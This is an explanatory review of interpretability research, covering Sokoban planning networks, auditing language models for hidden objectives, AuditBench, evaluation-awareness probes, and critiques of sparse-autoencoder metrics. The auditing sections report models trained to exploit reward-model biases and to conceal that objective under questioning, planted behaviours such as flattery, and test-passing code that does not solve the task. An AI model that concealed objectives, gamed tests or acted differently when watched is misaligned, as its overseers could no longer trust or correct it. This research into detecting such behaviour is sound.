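Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. It runs its three layers three times before each move. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so nobody gave it a way to predict the results of its moves.

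Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in this kind of network. They trained linear probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

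They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activations to represent the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases when they concerned the agent's own path, and in 80.6 per cent when they concerned a box's path. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It consists of examples where the agent seems to abandon a route that would not work.

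Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They too found that the network represents and follows a plan, but they could not find a value for each plan in its activations. They concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search.

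Their measurements also show that a concept can be readable from a network without affecting what the network does. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts, where 100 is perfect.

| What the probe read | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
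| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next target sounds most like a goal, but editing it hardly ever affected the agent's behaviour. An edit can also fail because the method is poor. On a more lenient measure, edits based on the probe for the agent's direction succeeded 20.7 per cent of the time. Later work raised this rate to 53.2 per cent by editing the network's channels directly.

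That work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly reverse-engineered the same network. The network stores its plan in 59 of its 96 channels, and most of those 59 represent a direction of movement. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

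The network starts path segments at both the boxes and the targets, and its weights extend each segment one square at a time. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a segment and erases it. When two directions are active at the same square, the more active one suppresses the other. The researchers used this to strengthen the weights that extend paths, and the network, trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 board.

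They argue that activity in the path channels works much like a value, because it spreads information about targets and obstacles and selects between competing paths. If so, the network contained at least part of what the 2024 study failed to find, but in a different form.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment, with a learned value that differs from its reward. The reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, but activity in the path channels does not depend on a path's length. The agent usually takes short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers were able to use this to make it take the longer of two paths.

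The study is good evidence that model-free training can produce something like internal search, which the CoinRun experiments did not establish. It is less clear that the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into many weights, and the researchers did not identify a score for complete plans. They acknowledge that the difference between this aim and the reward is harmless. A test that separated the targets from something that always accompanied them in training, as the CoinRun test did by moving the coin, would reveal more about what the search is for.

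### Transformers that optimise as they read

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesises a different kind of internal optimisation, in which a transformer trained to predict the next token learns to fit a small model to the text it has read so far, using steps like those of gradient descent. The small model's parameters exist only as activations in the transformer.

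For example, suppose a network has to continue the series 1, 2, 4, and each number is w times the one before. The error of a guess for w on the numbers so far is

L(w) = ½ × [(2 − w × 1)² + (4 − w × 2)²].

At w = 0, the slope of L is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 gives w = 2. The predicted next number is 2 × 4 = 8. In general, one step from zero predicts

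η × Σ xᵢ₊₁ × (xᵢ × xₜ),

where xₜ is the latest number and the sum runs over the earlier pairs. This is a weighted sum of earlier numbers, with weights that depend on products with the latest one, and a simple form of attention computes exactly such sums. The paper proves that transformers with this kind of attention can minimise squared error within a single pass.

A network that did this would be optimising in a literal sense, but this is weak evidence that it has a goal of its own. It would be minimising its prediction error on the text so far, which closely resembles its training loss. The procedure does not steer events outside the network, and Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that it does not amount to agentic behaviour.

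### An audit for a hidden objective

Nobody has mapped a large language model in as much detail as the Sokoban network. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the available tools could still uncover a model's objective. They gave a model an objective and asked teams who did not know what it was to investigate. By their definition, a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including ones outside its training, whether or not it represents the objective internally.

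Researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on synthetic documents that described these biases as findings of a study at Oxford. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases and left the other five out of this training. They also trained it to hide its objective when questioned.

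The model increasingly exploited the other five biases, which it would not have done if it had merely learned 47 habits. It also exploited new biases described in news articles in its prompt, and did so more when the articles attributed them to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. Versions trained without the synthetic documents showed these behaviours much less. These tests are good evidence that the model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour.

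Four teams then investigated the model. Three received its weights and a sample of its training data, in which about one in 10,000 text sequences came from the synthetic documents.

| Team | Access | How the team found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder features and prefilled answers | 31 |
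| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers and searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find the objective | Over 70 |

In prefilling, an investigator writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Team 3 began answers with what looked like a private note about what not to mention. Some continuations referred to reward models and the Oxford study. The team was already planning to search for "reward model" when it found the documents by searching for a fictional name that happened to recur in them.

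Team 4 had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so its failure does not show that an audit needs the weights. Team 3 had both but in practice used only queries and the data, which suggests that the data made the main difference. The comparison is imprecise because there were only four teams, and they differed in size and background.

### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

The researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active features. One of these features responded most strongly to documents about reward-model biases. The autoencoder seemed to have exposed information that the model had learned but would not disclose.

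After the game, Marks and colleagues tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which uses a small separate model to rank documents by similarity of meaning. One of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. The search did not use the audited model, so Team 1's feature may have become active simply because the sentence resembled the documents.

Other results are more favourable to sparse autoencoders. Semantic search usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe containing chocolate, but sparse autoencoder features for reward-model biases were active on some of these examples. Two such features were active on more than 90 per cent of the markers that open the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats. This suggests the model linked the biases to its role as an assistant, which a search of the documents could not have shown.

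The evidence that these features cause the behaviour is harder to interpret. Changing them strongly affected how likely the model was to produce biased text, but for some biases, strengthening the feature made that text less likely. Marks and colleagues do not know why. A feature could also encode knowledge that reward models have biases, and a model could have that knowledge without any tendency to exploit the biases.

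### A replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using direct preference optimisation instead of reinforcement learning. This model also learned to exploit the biases held back from training.

Marks and colleagues obtained information about the biases in 11.4 per cent of attempts by having their model continue a text about the assistant, instead of questioning the assistant directly. In the replication, this method almost never worked after the model had been trained to resist questioning.

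A sparse autoencoder produced a lead, even though it had not been trained on the synthetic documents. One of its features was active both on those documents and where the model exploited various biases, for example by adding a country's population or recommending a film. In the original Llama model, however, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor might not have recognised its importance. The researchers already knew the objective and did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped.

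### Testing the tools on many models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a larger scale. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour they made four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit the behaviour. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each of the 56 models and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

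With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations were less effective. They averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone, on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On targets with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

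The investigator did not always guess correctly, even when it had useful evidence. One model wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, features related to regulation helped the investigator identify a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 in 16 with chat alone. With some tools that only prompted the model, however, it succeeded in 15. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same features.

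The benchmark tests whether investigators can discover a model's behaviours, which is easier than establishing its objective. An investigator can correctly report that a model flatters users without knowing why. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning alters a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, whereas ordinary training may spread the causes of a behaviour more widely.

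Given these success rates, an audit that finds nothing may prove little. On the hardest targets, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent. If we start with an even chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator never reports one that does not exist, finding nothing lowers that chance only from 50 to 44 per cent. On the easiest targets, the best tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time, so finding nothing would lower the chance to 12 per cent. Auditors of a new model do not know which of these cases it resembles.

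### Activations and awareness of tests

Developers have begun to use these tools on models they release. In the alignment assessment of one model, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which trace how features influence one another and the output) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

Researchers can use a probe to check a model's activations for signs that it recognises it is in a test, since its chain of thought may not mention this. But a model can also represent the idea of a test because the prompt discusses tests, without treating its own situation as one, and the probe may not distinguish the two cases.

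Altering a model's internal representations can help to show whether its behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. In a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic describes inhibiting a model's representations of evaluation awareness and then testing it for deception, sycophancy and other behaviour. If a model behaves worse after this change, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. The change might also have disrupted the model in other ways, so researchers need to compare it with random changes of the same size. If behaviour stays the same, it may not have depended on recognising the test, or the intervention may have left the model's awareness intact. As with metagaming, awareness of a test does not by itself show that a model seeks reward.

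*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card underestimates the model's awareness of being evaluated and that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that never appears in the text. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay claims that the card states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

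## How can an explanation of a network's internals be scored?

Auditors who judge a model by its internals need to know whether their explanation of those internals is right. Nobody has a full, correct explanation of a large network to check theirs against, so researchers rely on proxies. They train interpretability tools on objectives and compare the tools by metrics, and both can miss what the researchers care about, just as a chatbot's training objectives and metrics can.

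### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list h of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder uses h to build a reconstruction x̂. In the basic version, training lowers

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|hᵢ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the active features. Nothing in the formula refers to the concepts the network uses. Researchers hope that if a few features are enough to rebuild the activations, those features will turn out to be the network's concepts.

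*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case where this hope fails. An autoencoder with unlimited features could have a separate one for every pattern of activations. It would need only one active feature at a time and would reconstruct every pattern perfectly, but it would explain nothing.

A more realistic failure is feature absorption. Suppose a network represents "pig" by adding a pig direction to a general "mammal" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature in the combined direction needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ for the same reconstruction. Training therefore favours using the combined feature for pigs and leaving the "mammal" feature inactive on them. In a language model, a feature for words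 that begin with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how often the training objective leads to the right features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. But three of the four kinds recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43 per cent, so the form of the sparsity constraint strongly affects recovery. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly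 all of them.

### Loss recovered

Reconstruction error treats all activations alike, although some matter more than others to the network's output. Researchers therefore also run the network with the reconstruction in place of the original activations and measure the cross-entropy loss:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

H is the network's original loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activity, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace that activity. If these are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0 nats, the score is (3.4 − 11.0)/(3.0 − 11.0) = 7.6/8.0, or 95 per cent.

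This score makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because the baseline is the network with the layer removed. That network's loss of 11 is what a model would get by guessing evenly among 60,000 tokens. If removing the layer had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 80 per cent.

The remaining 0.4 nats can be a large loss of ability, since the network typically gives the correct next token a third less probability than before. The damage may also be uneven. If it all fell on one token in twenty, the loss on those tokens would rise by 8 nats, and their probability would fall by a factor of about 3,000. The network might then have lost one skill entirely, even with a score of 95 per cent.

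### Better scores, better features?

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether improving such scores brings other benefits. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds and evaluated them on eight metrics. Some metrics measure reconstruction, while others test how well features match known concepts or distinguish between concepts. One metric, automated interpretability, has a language model describe a feature from texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which other texts will activate it.

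Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better scores on the other metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, reconstructed slightly worse than the leading kinds but did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Adding more features made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. A developer who tracked only loss recovered and automated interpretability would have missed this, because both generally improved as features were added.

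The additional metrics are also proxies. One way to test them is to apply them to networks that have learned nothing, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The automated interpretability scores for the trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. Scores were close to chance for a control in which random noise replaced the representation of each input token.

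Explanations of a random network's features probably score well because text already has a structure that the network partly preserves. A feature that responds only to the word "table" is easy to describe, so its explanation scores well even if the network has learned nothing about tables. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

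Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained network and made part of the autoencoder random. In their mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This hardly affected the scores. Across their tests, they report that the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

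But the constraint is looser than it sounds. In the 2,304 dimensions of the model Korznikov and colleagues mainly used, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction at the 0.8 limit can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to its starting point, so these autoencoders could learn a lot. Completely fixed random directions are a cleaner test. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, but in one comparison they matched the fully trained autoencoder at detecting concepts. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

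In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the metrics in SAEBench, which he had helped create, and found that two failed basic checks. The first, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how far switching off the autoencoder's gender features corrects the classifier. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the true features, but this metric ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. The second, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts unchanged. When the tests removed 500 features, scores on both metrics fell as the autoencoders trained.

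These two metrics were among the five that had favoured Matryoshka autoencoders, so the case for that design is now weaker. The most reliable metric, a test of concept detection on 113 datasets, distinguished very different autoencoders well but similar ones poorly. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. On several metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who used only one seed would probably have reported a chance result as an improvement.

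### Tests on practical tasks

A more direct check is whether sparse autoencoders help with a task people already care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on prompts that included some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and tested them on prompts with new jailbreaks.

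A linear probe on the activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in the new jailbreaks. A probe that used one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to harmful intent.

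The features did help the DeepMind team notice accidental differences in formatting between its harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on such problems with simple methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still expected them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

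Sam Marks, a co-author of the auditing study described above, replied that the experiment tested something else. He argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into human concepts, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by excluding features they recognise as irrelevant. Another reader pointed out that the network's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the researchers' definition. An accurate account of the network's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the researchers' labels, but it might predict the network's behaviour better.

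The DeepMind team answered that it had changed direction because several applications had failed, not just this one, and that such a large gap was still a bad sign. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. The experiment is good evidence that these autoencoders were a poor tool for detecting harmful intent, but weaker evidence about whether their features describe the network correctly.

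### Causal scrubbing

These tests score a tool or a whole set of features. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, scores a specific explanation by replacing all the activity that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct.

Suppose a network reads two numbers and reports whether their sum is odd or even. An explanation claims that part A of the network determines whether the first number is odd, that part B does the same for the second number, and that part C has no role. For the input (3, 4), the test goes as follows:

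1. Replace A's activity with its activity on another input whose first number is odd, such as (7, 2).
2. Replace B's activity with its activity on another input whose second number is even, such as (5, 8).
3. Replace C's activity with its activity on any input at all.
4. Let the rest of the network finish the calculation, and check whether it still answers "odd".

If the explanation is right, the replacements should make no difference. If A also passes on the size of the first number, and later parts use that size, the mixture of 7 and 8 may lead to a wrong answer. Researchers repeat the replacements over many inputs and measure how much the loss rises. This is a stricter test than removing C alone, because it also checks the claim that A passes on nothing that matters except whether the first number is odd or even.

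A good score can still mislead. If every detail of every part matters under an explanation, the test permits no real replacements, and the explanation gets a perfect score without explaining anything. The score is therefore informative only if we also know how much the explanation rules out. Errors can also cancel. If one part normally makes the answers slightly worse, replacing its activity may improve them enough to hide a mistake about another part.

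### Compact proofs

Causal scrubbing tests a sample of inputs and replacements. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy through a short calculation.

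Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that find the largest number in a list. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of how the network works.

Now suppose the proposed explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, the verifier can check how much more attention the larger one gets. It can also check how strongly attention to each number favours that number as the answer. From these figures it calculates the worst the network could do on any list. If attention does not follow size, the worst case is bad and the bound is low.

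Scoring both the bound and the length of the proof catches the empty explanations that can pass causal scrubbing. If an explanation rules nothing out, the verifier must check all 16.8 million cases, so the bound is exact but the proof is as long as it can be. A short but wrong explanation gives a poor bound. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade how faithful an explanation is.

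The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern. Suppose 100 of these could each raise or lower the correct answer's score by 0.1. If their signs are random, they will typically change the score by a total of about 1. A proof has to allow for all of them lowering the score, for a total of 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the network still answers correctly in practice, but the proof fails. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees for typical cases might eventually replace worst-case ones. Their networks had a single layer and were trained on a toy task, so the method is still far from use on a language model. The proofs also gave them no fundamentally new insight into how the networks worked.

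### Several explanations for one network

Several explanations of the same network can pass a strict test. This adds to the earlier problem that two networks with the same outputs may work differently inside.

Consider a network that should output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It has two internal units, u and v, and its output is u − 2v:

| Switches on | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
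| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In one explanation, the network counts the switches that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. In another, it works out whether at least one switch is on (u − v) and whether both are (v), then subtracts the second result from the first. The explanations use different internal variables, but both correctly predict every output and what happens when researchers replace the value of one of the explanation's variables with its value on another input. Neither this kind of test nor causal scrubbing can therefore distinguish between them.

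*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that a small network could have several incompatible explanations that pass the same criteria. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a many-to-many relationship in which an algorithm can fit several circuits and a circuit can fit several algorithms. The problem affects both researchers who start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network and those who start with a circuit and try to describe it.

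An explanation may still be useful. Smith and colleagues doubt that networks contain one true set of concepts, but they think an approximate account could be enough to debug a failure or detect deception. Marks goes further and argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. This reply works when the rival explanations agree on whatever we want to predict. For example, either account of the switch network is good enough for predicting its output. The reply works less well if a model is honest under one explanation and only appears honest under another, because we ask in order to predict what the model will do in cases nobody has tested.

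### Testing whether two networks share an explanation

Sun and Toneva propose comparing explanations without writing them down. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so their method uses a sample.

One method scores whether two networks share an explanation. It makes variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the task, so the variants should have the same explanation as the original. It then checks whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how well a linear map relates them. If the two networks share an explanation, each should be closer about half the time. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if a network's own variants are always closer. A split of 60 to 40 in favour of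 its own variants gives 0.8.

The first test of the method used networks whose algorithms were already known. It involved six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 transformers built for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted the numbers. Networks with the same algorithm scored high with one another. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. The method could detect degrees of similarity that accuracy would not reveal, since all 600 networks were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

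Sun and Toneva then studied language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one circuit for this task and GPT-2 models use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If further work confirms such results, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that is impractical to analyse.

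The method does not fully avoid non-uniqueness, because researchers must already know which components are irrelevant to the task to make variants of a network. In the language-model experiment, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies, so a mistake in those circuits could carry over into the comparison. A high score also does not reveal what the shared explanation is, so researchers must still work that out for at least one of the networks.
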